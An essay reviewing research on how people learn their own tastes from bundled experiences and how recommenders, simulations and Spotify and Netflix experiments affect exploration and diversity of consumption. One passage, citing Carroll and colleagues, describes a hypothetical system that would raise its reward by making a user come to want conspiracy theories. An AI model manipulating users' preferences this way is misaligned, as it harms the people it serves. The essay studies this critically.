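In a bandit model, each option comes by itself, so a person always knows what she has enjoyed. But songs, films and meals are mixtures, and someone who loves a song may not know whether it was the voice, the drumming or the words. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a person who has to work out her tastes from mixtures that somebody else has chosen.

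Her enjoyment of a mixture is

u = α + Σᵢ xᵢβᵢ + ε

where α is a baseline she knows, xᵢ is the amount of ingredient i, βᵢ is how much she truly likes it, and ε is random variation, such as her mood that day. She estimates the βs by least squares regression, which means choosing the values that best fit everything she has experienced so far. Nobody does this in their head, of course. But the formula also describes a person who starts with rough beliefs about her tastes and revises them by the laws of probability. After each experience,

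new estimates = old estimates + weights × (enjoyment − expected enjoyment)

The difference in brackets is called the consumption surprise. The weights depend on which ingredients she has had together in the past.

Suppose music has two ingredients, singing and drumming, each worth 5 points to a listener. She has heard one unaccompanied song, one drum solo and eight tracks with equal amounts of both, and she now thinks singing is worth 6 and drumming is worth 4. The random variation has a variance of 1.

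When she hears another track with both, she expects 10 points above the baseline and on average gets 10, because her two mistakes cancel out. A service could play her such tracks for years without giving her any reason to correct either mistake. She would also be satisfied with the service, since every track would be about as good as she expected.

Now suppose she hears an unaccompanied song. She expects 6 and on average gets 5. Her estimate for singing falls from 6 to about 5.65, and her estimate for drumming rises from 4 to about 4.31, although she heard no drumming. Drumming rises because, if singing is worth less than she thought, the drums must have contributed more to the eight tracks she enjoyed.

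After her ten tracks, she has a good idea how much she likes the combination but a poor idea which part she likes. The variance of her estimate of the difference between the two tastes is 17 times that of her estimate of their sum. If she had heard five unaccompanied songs and five drum solos instead, her total expected squared error would have been 0.4 instead of 1.06, even though she would have heard less music. Della Lena and colleagues prove that, for a given number of experiences of equal size, people learn fastest when they have each ingredient by itself, equally often.

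Mixtures can even make a mistake worse. Suppose the next track has 10% more drumming than singing. The listener underrates drumming, so she expects 10.4 points but gets 10.5 on average. She can't tell where the extra enjoyment came from, so she credits a little of it to singing, which she already overrates. The effect is tiny in this case, and it disappears if one ingredient clearly dominates the track.

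### Exposure that halts, slows or speeds learning

A music service could deliberately stop a listener from learning her tastes by choosing mixtures in which her overestimates and underestimates cancel. If she overrated singing by 2 points and underrated drumming by 1, it would have to play tracks with twice as much drumming as singing. The service would need to know both her true tastes and her mistaken beliefs about them, and no real service knows that much. A simpler way to stop her from learning about one feature is to leave it out of every mixture, which a recommender can easily do without anyone intending it.

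Della Lena and colleagues also consider a service that knows only what people have consumed together. They find that it slows learning most by repeating the dominant combination in the person's history, and speeds it most, at least for the next step, by going against that combination. The table continues the illustration with possible next tracks that all have the same overall size.

| Next track | Total expected squared error of her two estimates afterwards |
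|---|---|
| None | 1.059 |
| Singing and drumming together, as usual | 1.056 |
| Singing alone | 0.731 |
| More singing and less drumming than usual | 0.559 |

The usual track teaches her almost nothing, because it repeats a measurement she has already made eight times. The last track nearly halves her error, because it measures the difference between the two ingredients, which she knows least about. In the model, this track contains a negative amount of drumming, meaning less than some reference level. A service that can't go below zero has to approximate it by favouring ingredients she has rarely heard together with others.

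A correlation-breaking mixture of goods can teach a person a lot at first, but repeating it isn't enough, because any single mixture measures her taste for only one combination. In a simulation with two goods by Della Lena and colleagues, repeating the same mixture quickly brought the person closer to her true tastes, but she didn't fully learn them. She did when she alternated between the two goods, one at a time.

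The paper calls repetition of the dominant combination "popularity-biased" exposure and compares it to Netflix's Top 10 lists and Amazon's best-seller rankings. The comparison is loose, because popular items in the model are the ones that have been prominent in this person's own past, while a best-seller list contains what is popular with everybody. For someone with ordinary tastes, these may be much the same. But for a listener who has played only folk for years, the national Top 10 would offer something different, while a playlist of more folk would keep her from learning. The result therefore applies more directly to an assistant that exploits known preferences than to popularity bias in the usual sense.

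Bundles can also help people discover what they like. Della Lena and colleagues suggest that many people bought Microsoft Office mainly for its word processor and came to value the spreadsheet because it was in the same package. In the model, a seller who knows a customer's mistakes, and cares enough about future sales, will protect her high opinion of a product she overrates if that opinion earns more than the best profit available from her true tastes. If her true favourite would be more profitable, the seller will help her find it.

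Della Lena and colleagues offer no evidence that people update their tastes in this way. They apply the formula to 680 films to illustrate the mechanism, not to test it, treating each film as a bundle of actors and its box-office takings as the audience's enjoyment. The problem with bundles is clear in the case of Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint, who appeared in exactly the same films in the data, the Harry Potter series, so the data can't be used to work out which of them audiences had paid to see.

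### Recommending to people who are still learning

A person who stops learning is also a worse source of information for the recommender. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* calculates how much worse a system does when it learns from someone who is still learning. In its model, the user accepts a suggestion unless her experience clearly shows something else is better. The system's goal is to find her best option with at most a small probability of error, δ.

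If the system received the payoffs, the number of suggestions it needed would grow in proportion to log(1/δ), where δ is the chance of error. With only a yes or no from a typical user of this kind, the number grows in proportion to 1/δ. Reducing the chance of error from 10% to 1% would take about twice as many suggestions in the first case and about ten times as many in the second. No method can avoid the faster growth in the second case, because it is possible to construct two users with different favourites who, with some small probability, give exactly the same answers for a very long time.

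The solution is to wait. In the first phase, the system lets the user build up experience and gives her rejections little weight. Once she has seen enough for her answers to be reliable, it drops an option the first time she rejects it. The researchers compared this two-phase system with a leading method that treats every answer as equally reliable. With 100 options and a target error rate of at most 1%, the two-phase system found the best option in all 1,000 simulated cases and needed about 20,000 suggestions. The other method needed about 28,000 and was wrong 7% of the time because it relied on misleading early answers.

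In a follow-up, *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, the same researchers (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) study a system that offers a user two items at a time and learns from which one she picks. Like the players in the fruit game, she may keep turning down the best item because she underrates it, and she then learns nothing about it or similar items. The researchers describe a vicious circle in which past recommendations bias what she knows, and what she knows biases the feedback the system uses for its next recommendations.

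Their system can break out of the circle as long as the user keeps learning, but it improves more slowly when she learns slowly. Its regret grows roughly as T^(½ + γ), where T is the number of rounds and γ is higher the more slowly she learns or the more erratically she chooses. When γ is close to zero, quadrupling the rounds roughly doubles the regret. As γ approaches ½, quadrupling the rounds almost quadruples the regret, which means the system has almost stopped improving. A company that wants good predictions therefore has some reason to keep its users learning. That reason is weak if the company judges predictions only by whether people accept what it offers, since a listener who knows only folk will keep accepting folk.

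### What happens when the assumptions fail

In all these models, the person's true tastes never change. If tastes do change, it is harder to say how much a blocked experiment harms her. Suppose option B in the illustration is an acquired taste, worth more to her each time she has it. Then she loses more than 0.2 a round when the assistant withholds it. But if she grows fond of A through familiarity, until it is worth 0.8 to her, she ends up better off than someone who discovered B at its original 0.7. In that case, it is not obvious that she should mind never finding out about B.

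Assistants can also cause such changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical man, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw some. His first exposure counts as −100 points and each later one as +100. If a system adds up his satisfaction as he feels it at the time and plans more than two steps ahead, it will get the highest total by making him want conspiracy theories.

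Holding a system to Bob's original wishes avoids that result but creates another problem, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. The system holds a user to the preferences he had when it learned them. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what its user, Charlie, approves of at the start and then optimises for that. If he begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would soon have questioned them on his own. This is close to the worry about lost discovery, but it doesn't require Charlie to have had a hidden preference that he failed to find.

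Some newer work still explicitly assumes that preferences are fixed. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models people who work out what they want as an assistant shows them possibilities, but the assistant can only bring out wishes they were already disposed to have.

The models also mostly leave out information from other sources, and a little of it can make a big difference. Suppose the person in the illustration has heard from ten friends with similar tastes, seven of whom liked B, and she gives each report as much weight as a try of her own. After her first failure, her average for B is 7 out of 11, or 0.64. That is still above 0.5, so she keeps asking for B, and an assistant that supplies her most frequent request will give it to her. Knowing how options are related can have the same effect. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* identifies cases in which someone who never deliberately explores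 still finds the best option. In one, she knows the total value of two options. If she knew that A and B were worth 1.2 together, she could infer from A's value of 0.5 that B was worth 0.7.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) tested whether people can form preferences from examples and explanations alone. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent, without trying any on, and to answer ten questions, each about one feature, such as the neckline or the material. Every participant was unsure about at least one feature. Participants went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they asked for and saw examples, and in 75% of the cases where they read an explanation.

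But stating a preference is weak evidence that someone has learned what they value. The researchers didn't check whether people would have liked the sweaters they described, and some people may have answered only because they felt they ought to by then. Telling people about a feature probably works better for the width of a hiking boot than for the sound of qawwali. The agents they tested were also poor at giving this kind of help. In a benchmark with simulated shoppers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, led shoppers to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had their full preferences from the start, but 27.6% of the time when it had to help them form those preferences over five turns of conversation.

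Finally, the person in the illustration never reflects on how much she knows, so she treats one failed try of B as seriously as she would treat a hundred. A more thoughtful person would realise that a single try is weak evidence. The exploratory programs in Pandya and colleagues' experiment account for this in a simple way, by scoring each option by its average so far plus √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the total number of tries and nᵢ is the number of tries of that option. After 99 rounds of A and one failed try of B, A scores about 0.81 and B scores about 3.03. Someone who chose this way would ask for B, and if she got A instead, she would ask for B again in the next round.

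Her persistence is enough to overcome an assistant that follows her most frequent request, because her requests for B will eventually outnumber the rest. Persistence may also be why the learner who leaned towards promising options was not harmed by the wrong robot in Chan and colleagues' simulations. It won't work on an assistant that dismisses every request for B as a mistake, and it can't help someone who doesn't know that B exists.

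## Narrower choices and more similar choices in simulations

The assistive bandit has one person and one robot. Researchers studying recommenders more often simulate a whole platform with many users and track how their choices change. Some report that each user's choices get narrower, and others that different users' choices get more alike. One can happen without the other, and only narrowing has much to do with whether people learn their own tastes.

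### Three measures

Suppose one listener hears only jazz and another hears only folk. If both start spending half their listening time on pop, each hears more varied music, and the two become more alike. If both then return to their original genres, each one's listening narrows, and the two become less alike.

Individual diversity can be measured by entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's listening that goes to genre i. Entropy is 0 for someone who listens to only one genre, 1 for someone who splits her time equally between two, and 2 for someone who splits it equally among four.

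Homogenization means different people's choices become more alike. A common measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of genres both people hear divided by the number at least one hears. It is 0 if they share no genres and 1 if they hear the same genres.

Concentration is the share of all listening that goes to the most popular genres. Researchers often measure it with the Gini coefficient:

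G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the total listening to genre i, n is the number of genres, and x̄ is the average listening per genre. G is 0 if every genre gets equal time and approaches 1 if one genre out of many gets nearly all of it.

| | One hears jazz, the other folk | Each spends half her time on pop | Both hear only pop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each listener | 0 | 1 | 0 |
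| Jaccard index of the pair | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient across the three genres | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

From the first column to the second, the listeners' choices become more alike and less concentrated, because nobody played pop in the first. In the last column, each listener's choices are as narrow as in the first, but everyone's choices are now the same.

Of these measures, entropy bears most directly on personal learning. What the jazz listener learns about pop doesn't depend on whether the folk listener hears it too. If pop was new to both, they both learned something from the change that made them more alike. Homogenization and concentration affect learning less directly. Friends who all hear the same music have nothing unfamiliar to recommend to each other, and musicians may stop making what few people play. Even entropy, like any measure of individual diversity, is only a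 rough guide to exploration.

### A feedback loop among people who know what they like

When a company retrains its recommender on behaviour that earlier recommendations influenced, it creates a feedback loop. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated such a loop with 100 users whose tastes never change. Ten new items appear at each step, and each user takes one item that she hasn't had before. She picks the item with the highest score:

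(position in the recommended list)^−0.8 × (the part of its value she already knows)

On average, she already knows 98% of an item's value to her. But an item in tenth place has to look 6.3 times as good as the item in first place before she will choose it.

Chaney and colleagues compared four ordinary recommenders with one that ranked items at random and an "ideal" one that had access to every user's true tastes. The ordinary ones ranked items by popularity, by attributes, by the choices of a user's friends, or by matrix factorization, which infers hidden features of users and items from who chose what. The researchers paired each user with the person the recommender treated as most similar to her, then compared the pair's Jaccard index with the same pair's index under ideal recommendations.

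With recommenders trained only once, after 50 steps, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When retrained at every step after the tenth, all four ordinary recommenders made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have, and the effect kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. Users who got less value also tended to be those whose choices overlapped most with their nearest neighbour's.

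Almost all of this loss occurs because the order of the list steers users towards items that they could have recognised as worse, rather than because they don't know their own tastes. They know almost everything about what they like from the start, and they can't learn the rest, because they take each item only once and learn nothing from it about the others. The loss is a good reason to dislike the recommender, but it is a different problem from people being stopped from discovering what they value.

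Chaney and colleagues also conclude that the loop leads users to consume a narrower range of items, but their measure can't show this. Every user takes exactly one new item per step, so after 100 steps everyone has had 100 different items, whatever the recommender did. Those items may have been more similar in kind, but the overlap between two people's choices doesn't measure that.

*T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran it 400 times for each recommender. It found the same general pattern, with mild homogenization when the recommender was trained once and much more when it was retrained repeatedly. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the feedback loop, because a recommender trained only once can never recommend items that arrived later, which may account for part of the difference.

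The same four researchers also found that the results depend heavily on how users are paired. As they explain in *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021), they at first wrongly assumed that Chaney's team paired users by their true tastes. The mistake changed one line out of hundreds in their code. With that version, matrix factorization and attribute matching made users *less* alike than ideal recommendations did, but with Chaney's pairing, every recommender made them more alike.

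A likely explanation is that a recommender gives similar lists to users it classifies as similar, so pairing users by the recommender's own measure of similarity selects the pairs it is making more alike. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids this problem, and still found more overlap than under ideal recommendations. The claim that the loop makes the whole population more alike is therefore better supported than the claim about similar users.

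### Users who are unsure what they like

Most earlier models assumed that users already knew their own preferences, as *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* points out. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* drops that assumption and gets quite different results.

In this simulation, each user chooses 20 items from 200, one at a time and without repeats. She doesn't know how much she will like an item until she has tried it. Each time she tries one, she also learns something about similar items, and she learns most about the closest matches. At each step she takes the item that looks best, without planning ahead.

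The researchers give an example with four items, which we can think of as styles of music. Country and gospel are close to folk, and qawwali is further away. A listener first expects 0 from every style, where 0 is an average experience. She tries folk and gets 0.5. If half of any surprise carries over to a close style and a quarter to a distant one, she now expects 0.25 from country and gospel but only 0.125 from qawwali, so she tries country or gospel next.

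Now suppose folk was a disappointment, worth −0.5. She expects −0.25 from the neighbours and −0.125 from qawwali, so qawwali looks better. But she is also less sure about qawwali. The variance of her estimate is 0.94, compared with 0.75 for country or gospel. The model scores each style as

expected value − ½ × γ × variance

where γ is her dislike of risk. If γ is above 4/3, she chooses country or gospel even though she expects to enjoy it less.

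Users in the full simulation narrow their choices in the same way without any recommender. On average, consecutive choices become closer together over time. The narrowing is stronger when users learn more about similar items from each item they try, and when they are more averse to risk. It disappears when trying one item reveals nothing about any other, which is good evidence that learning causes the narrowing within the model.

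In this model, an item's value to a user has two parts, one common to everybody and one personal to her. The recommender has the common part for all 200 items and combines it with what she already believes. Users who get this information choose more varied items than users who don't, and on average they enjoy their choices more. But their choices also become more like one another's, because they have all received the same information about which items are generally good. Something similar happened when the jazz and folk listeners both took up pop.

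In this model, among users who have no recommender and don't mind risk, those with more varied choices were worse off on average. Users who like their first few items stay near them, while those who keep being disappointed keep moving to different areas, so varied choices can result from a long, unsuccessful search.

The simulation shows that people who are left alone may also narrow their choices, so an assistant that narrows people's choices has to be compared with a baseline that is also getting narrower. This is not evidence in favour of the folk listener's streaming service, because the simulated recommender tells people about parts of the catalogue they haven't explored, and the researchers didn't simulate an assistant that exploits known preferences.

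Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization*, simulated users who know their own tastes exactly but have only rough estimates of each item's quality and genre. Each user has a favourite point on a scale of genres, and an item's value to her is its quality minus its distance from that point. The paper measured individual diversity by the variance of the genres each user consumed, and differences between users by the variance of their average genres. Recommendations based on past behaviour drew these averages together, towards blockbusters, but barely changed how varied each user's consumption was.

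In that model, users who try an item learn about the item but nothing about themselves. A recommender therefore can't prevent or cause a discovery such as an unexpected love of qawwali.

Winecoff and colleagues compare Chaney's simulation with *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* and warn against attributing all the differences between these studies to what the users know, because the two also differ in how they define items, how users choose and what a recommendation is. Both find that recommendations make people more alike, as measured by the overlap between users, the only measure the two share.

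### The diversity paradox

Recommenders sometimes seem to make each person's choices more varied while making the population's choices less varied. Both effects can occur together, though researchers call this the diversity paradox. Suppose ten listeners each hear a different genre, and then all of them switch to spending half their time on pop. Each listener's entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, and the Gini coefficient across the eleven genres rises from 0.09 to 0.41.

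*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in a simulation built on Amazon purchases by 2,191 people in 1,561 product categories. The researchers simulated two years of shopping and retrained the recommenders every month. For each purchase, a simulated shopper either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose for herself. The researchers varied the adoption rate, the probability that she used the list, from 0 to 1.

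They measured individual diversity with a Gini coefficient for each shopper, which is lower when she spreads her purchases more evenly. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, this coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. Overall demand became more concentrated under most recommenders. The effect on how similar shoppers were to each other varied widely. LightGCN, which recommended only the 20 most popular categories, raised the average overlap between shoppers by up to 110%, while a neural network called NeuMF lowered it by up to 33%.

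In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), the same five researchers and Dino Pedreschi added listening records from Last.fm and followed each simulation month by month. At the end of the two years, people with higher adoption rates generally had more evenly spread choices, especially in music. But during each simulation, people's choices became steadily less even at every adoption rate. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory.

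An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the average individual Gini rises from 0.50 to 0.60 over two years without recommendations, and from 0.40 to 0.50 with them. People with recommendations then make narrower choices at the end than they did at the start, but their choices are still more varied than those of people without recommendations (0.50 against 0.60).

The comparison between groups is the right one for the argument about discovery, because premise 2 depends on what people would otherwise have tried. A decline over time doesn't support that premise if the same decline happens without a recommender, as it did here when Barlacchi and colleagues set the adoption rate to zero. "Illusory" is therefore too strong a word for the gain, which was real within the simulation, although it didn't stop the decline.

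It may not have been a gain in exploration, because the individual Gini covers only the things a person has already consumed. Someone who has only played folk scores 0, the same as someone who divides her time equally among a hundred genres. A listener with ten plays of folk and ten of jazz also scores 0. If she tries qawwali once, her score rises to 0.29, which counts as a loss of diversity. Some of the decline in diversity over time may therefore come from people accumulating things they tried once.

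The reverse can happen too. One recommender, SpectralCF, made individual Last.fm users' listening more even but hardly changed the number of people who had heard each artist. Barlacchi and colleagues interpret this as people shifting their attention among artists they already knew. ItemKNN, a simpler method that recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen, also made individual listening more even, but it led many people to try little-known artists they hadn't heard before.

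There is a deeper problem with using these simulations to study discovery. When a simulated person chooses for herself, her options are a mixture of 40% generally popular items, 40% items she has often chosen before and 20% items she has never had. The value of each option is

V = c + G × log(1 + s) + λ / (1 + s) + noise

where s is the item's popularity, G is the unevenness of her own history, λ sets a bonus for rare items, and c is her average number of past purchases or plays. Since c is the same for every item, it has no effect on which one she picks. Nothing else in the formula represents how much *she* would like the item. She has habits and is drawn to popular things, more strongly the more uneven her history is, but there is no fact about whether she would enjoy qawwali. The model can show what people are likely to choose again, but it has nothing for them to discover.

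### When listening changes the taste

*The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) simulates musical taste as a learning process, so its listeners have no fixed preferences to discover. Each encounter with music changes what a listener is disposed to like, through a balance between the comfort of the familiar and the reward of the new. Algorithmic selection reduced the diversity of listening only beyond a sharp threshold. Listeners with more cultural capital (roughly, cultural knowledge and experience) were better protected from developing the same tastes as everyone else. When algorithmic selection and the pressure to conform were both strong, the music on offer also became less varied.

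Di Matteo and Sacco compare their model with the music markets of Italy, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom. These countries differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference between their markets is due to algorithms. But the model does raise a problem with judging a recommender by its users' satisfaction. If people come to like whatever they are given, they will also be satisfied with a poor selection. In that case, their preferences would have changed, which is different from failing to learn about themselves.

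A related model adds boredom. Liking first grows with exposure and then declines, as Knight explains in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, so a platform that tests new music for a few weeks can reject something that listeners would have come to love. Suppose the folk listener gets 4 points from her first evening of qawwali and half a point more each time, up to 8, while folk stays at 6. Qawwali is worse than folk for the first four evenings, so a four-evening trial would record a failure every night. By the ninth evening she has made up everything she lost, and after that she gains 2 points an evening over folk until she tires of qawwali.

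The platform's predictions might be excellent throughout. If it predicts that she will dislike unfamiliar music and so never plays her enough of it for her to come to like it, she will go on disliking it, and the prediction will keep matching her listening records. Knight finds that a moderately inaccurate recommender can leave listeners better off in the long run, because its mistakes expose them to new styles and give them a break from overplayed ones. Too much inaccuracy makes them worse off again.

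### What the missing trials would have taught

None of these simulations measures how well people know their own tastes at the end, which is what the argument is ultimately about. But extending the four-style example shows how narrower choices could reduce what someone learns.

After one evening of folk, the listener has one evening left. If she spends it on country, the variances of her estimates for the two styles she still hasn't tried add up to 1.5. If she spends it on qawwali, they add up to 1.2. She tries two styles either way, but she learns more about the remaining ones from qawwali because it is less like folk. If her tastes for different styles were unrelated, the total would be 2 whichever she tried. How much less she learns from a narrow set of choices therefore depends on how closely her tastes are connected, which has to be measured in real listeners because running the simulation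 can't reveal it.

So simulations give only conditional support to premise 2. In them, a recommender can narrow what people try, for example by withholding music that takes time to appreciate. It can also widen people's choices, or make different people's choices more alike without changing how varied each person's choices are. The result depends on the recommender, the data and the measure, and we can't learn from simulations how often each result occurs on real platforms. In all of these simulations, a person still makes some of the choices or at least picks from a list, which an AI agent might do for her.

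The simulations provide even less evidence about premise 3. In Chaney's simulation, users already know their tastes almost completely, and in Barlacchi's they have no personal tastes to learn. Only the users in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* are both unsure what they like and able to find out, and their recommender is designed to inform them. A more direct test would give those same users a recommender that is retrained on their choices and mostly repeats them. Researchers could then measure how accurately the users predict their enjoyment of things they have never tried, and compare them with identical users who choose without a recommender.

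## What experiments on real recommenders found

Streaming companies routinely test their recommenders by randomly assigning people to receive different recommendations and comparing what they choose, and have published some of the results. Most of these studies measure what people played, which bears on premise 2, but not what they learned about their own tastes. One exception is an experiment on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site, in which researchers also asked people what they expected to like.

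### Narrower listening, but more listeners

The clearest evidence of narrowing comes from a podcast experiment reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020). Spotify ran it for two weeks in April and May 2019 on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. They all had a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home page, with ten suggestions. For 405,401 of them, a neural network chose the ten, mainly by predicting from each user's music which podcasts they would follow. The other 447,536 got the ten podcasts most popular with people of their own gender, age group and country.

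The personalized shelf raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, it lowered individual diversity, measured as the entropy of their listening across 13 categories, by 11.5%. It also made their listening less alike, raising a measure of how far each person's mix of categories was from the average mix by 6.0%. This combination of less diversity within each person's listening and more difference between people is the reverse of the diversity paradox.

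The 11.5% figure isn't a fair comparison, because the personalized shelf attracted people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, and they may have narrower interests. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast with either shelf. Nobody can directly observe who these people are, so the estimate relies on a statistical model, but the result is almost the same, a fall of 11.3%.

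Part of the fall may come from how Spotify labels podcasts. When a podcast has several category tags, the researchers split each play equally among them. A listener who plays one episode tagged as comedy, education, family and stories has the same entropy as someone who plays four podcasts from four different categories. If the personalized shelf had more podcasts with only one tag, entropy would fall even if people tried as many podcasts as before. Holtz and colleagues say they can't tell how much this contributed.

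A more important complication for the argument about discovery is that 36.3% more people played at least one podcast with the personalized shelf than with the popular one. Someone who plays none learns nothing about which podcasts she likes. The increase in streams came entirely from these extra listeners, since people who would have played a podcast anyway played slightly fewer. Average entropy across all users, counting people who played nothing as zero, was 21% *higher* with the personalized shelf. So the experiment can support premise 2 for people who would have explored anyway, but count against it for people who needed some encouragement to start.

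The shelf also affected listening elsewhere in the app, where both groups saw the same recommendations. Streams from outside the home page rose by 10.5%, and the entropy of those streams was 3.3% lower among people who had any. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations can change what people seek out for themselves. That may be right, but the count also includes episodes people play from their library after finding and following a podcast on the shelf. Those listeners are returning to a podcast that was recommended to them rather than searching for something new.

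The researchers followed the same users until mid-July. After the experiment ended, the differences between the groups quickly shrank, and some disappeared. It is reassuring that after two weeks of narrowed listening, people went back to roughly what they would have played otherwise. But this also suggests that few of the extra listeners found a podcast they loved enough to keep playing. However, Spotify showed podcasts on the home page much more in some weeks than in others, which also affected how much people listened.

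Other experiments have given mixed results. Holtz and colleagues cite one by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, in which personalization on a news website also reduced individual diversity. In another, by Lee and Hosanagar, a recommender left individual diversity the same or slightly higher but lowered aggregate diversity. The results may differ because the algorithms and settings were different, or because Lee and Hosanagar measured the spread of sales across products while Holtz and colleagues measured the spread of listening across categories.

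The podcast experiment also tested an early system. Spotify fixed each person's ten suggestions in advance and removed the shelf as soon as they played or followed any podcast. The suggestions never responded to what people played, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a feedback loop would have narrowed their listening further. Both groups also got recommendations, which leaves open what people would have tried without any.

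### Music that people choose for themselves

In a much larger study, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) compared the music Spotify selects for people with the music they select for themselves. They analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. Like Mok and colleagues, they judged how alike two songs are by how people combine songs in playlists. They counted a person's listening as varied if her songs were, on average, far from the centre of her taste.

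Almost all listeners chose more varied music for themselves than Spotify selected for them. Anderson and colleagues suggest that recommendations may push people towards a narrower range of music, or that people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want a change. If the folk listener plays an automatic folk station while she cooks and looks for unfamiliar music on Sundays, the station's music will be less varied than what she finds herself, even though the station hasn't narrowed the range of music she listens to.

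The researchers also compared the same paying users in July 2018 and July 2019. The variety of each person's listening was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between scores a year apart. Those whose listening became more varied had shifted away from programmed listening and towards choosing music themselves, especially from their own collections and playlists.

This was not an experiment, and Anderson and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Suppose a friend gives the folk listener a list of qawwali recordings and she makes them into a playlist. Her listening becomes more varied and the share selected by Spotify falls, but neither change caused the other. The study also counts charts and playlists compiled by Spotify's editors as programmed listening, so a drop in programmed listening doesn't always mean less use of a system that exploits known preferences. A person could also make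 her listening more varied just by returning to neglected albums in her own collection.

Listeners aged 45 and over chose less varied music for themselves than those aged 18 to 24 did, but got more varied music from Spotify's selections. If individuals change in the same way as they age, recommendations may do more to broaden listening at the age when people are least inclined to broaden it themselves. The comparison is between different generations, though, so it doesn't show whether individuals change this way.

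The study gives Spotify a commercial reason to care about variety. Among people who played similar amounts of music, those with the most varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service within a year than those with the least varied. Free users with varied listening were also up to 35 percentage points more likely to start paying. Variety may not be the cause, since people who love music might both listen widely and stay subscribed. Like the podcast experiment, the study describes Spotify in 2018 and 2019, and the service's recommender may behave differently now.

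### Away from the biggest titles on Netflix

Newer evidence from Netflix seems to point the other way. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) compares Netflix's current recommender with three alternatives. One recommends titles at random, one recommends the most popular titles to everyone, and one uses matrix factorization, the kind of method Netflix relied on about ten years earlier.

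The researchers simulated these alternatives rather than switching any Netflix users to them. They fitted a model of viewing choices to 35 days of data from early 2025, covering about two million American users and a catalog of roughly 7,000 titles. In the model, a title's appeal depends on how well it fits a person's viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The researchers then changed the recommendations in the model and calculated what people would have watched.

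| Recommendations | Change in the chance that a user watches something on a given day | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

All the figures are relative to the current recommender. Concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every title's share of viewing, which depends mostly on the biggest hits. By this measure, the current system spreads viewing almost as widely as random recommendations and much more widely than the older methods. By the Gini coefficient, however, none of the alternatives differs from the current system by more than about 1%. The researchers also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization, so the comparison may overstate the current system's advantage.

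To check the model, Netflix ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, promoting some kinds of titles and demoting others. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they did watch. This is good support for the model's predictions about modest changes, but weaker support for its predictions about replacing the whole recommender. The model assumes that people would respond to random recommendations as they did to the old ones, but they would probably stop trusting recommendations that became random.

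Zielnicki and colleagues also worked out why people watch what Netflix recommends. They compared the chance that someone watches a title Netflix has recommended to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arises because Netflix picks people who were already more likely to watch the title. Another 42% arises because a recommendation affects those people more than it would affect others, and the remaining 7% is the effect it would have on anybody. Recommendations made the most difference for moderately popular titles, which appeal strongly to a particular group who might not otherwise find them.

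A real experiment found a shift in the same direction. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other got every improvement Netflix introduced in that time, such as new training methods and changes in how much weight the system gives to plays and ratings.

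The improved system recommended fewer of the most popular 5% of titles and more of the moderately popular ones (those between the top 5% and the bottom half). People's viewing shifted the same way. The concentration of recommendations fell by 5.7% and that of plays by 1.2%. The least popular half of the catalogue hardly gained.

Viewing hours also rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles per person rose by 1.2%, which is about a quarter of a title for someone who would have played 20 in those two months. These effects are small, but they come from only two months of routine engineering, and Netflix attributes about 80% of its viewing to recommendations.

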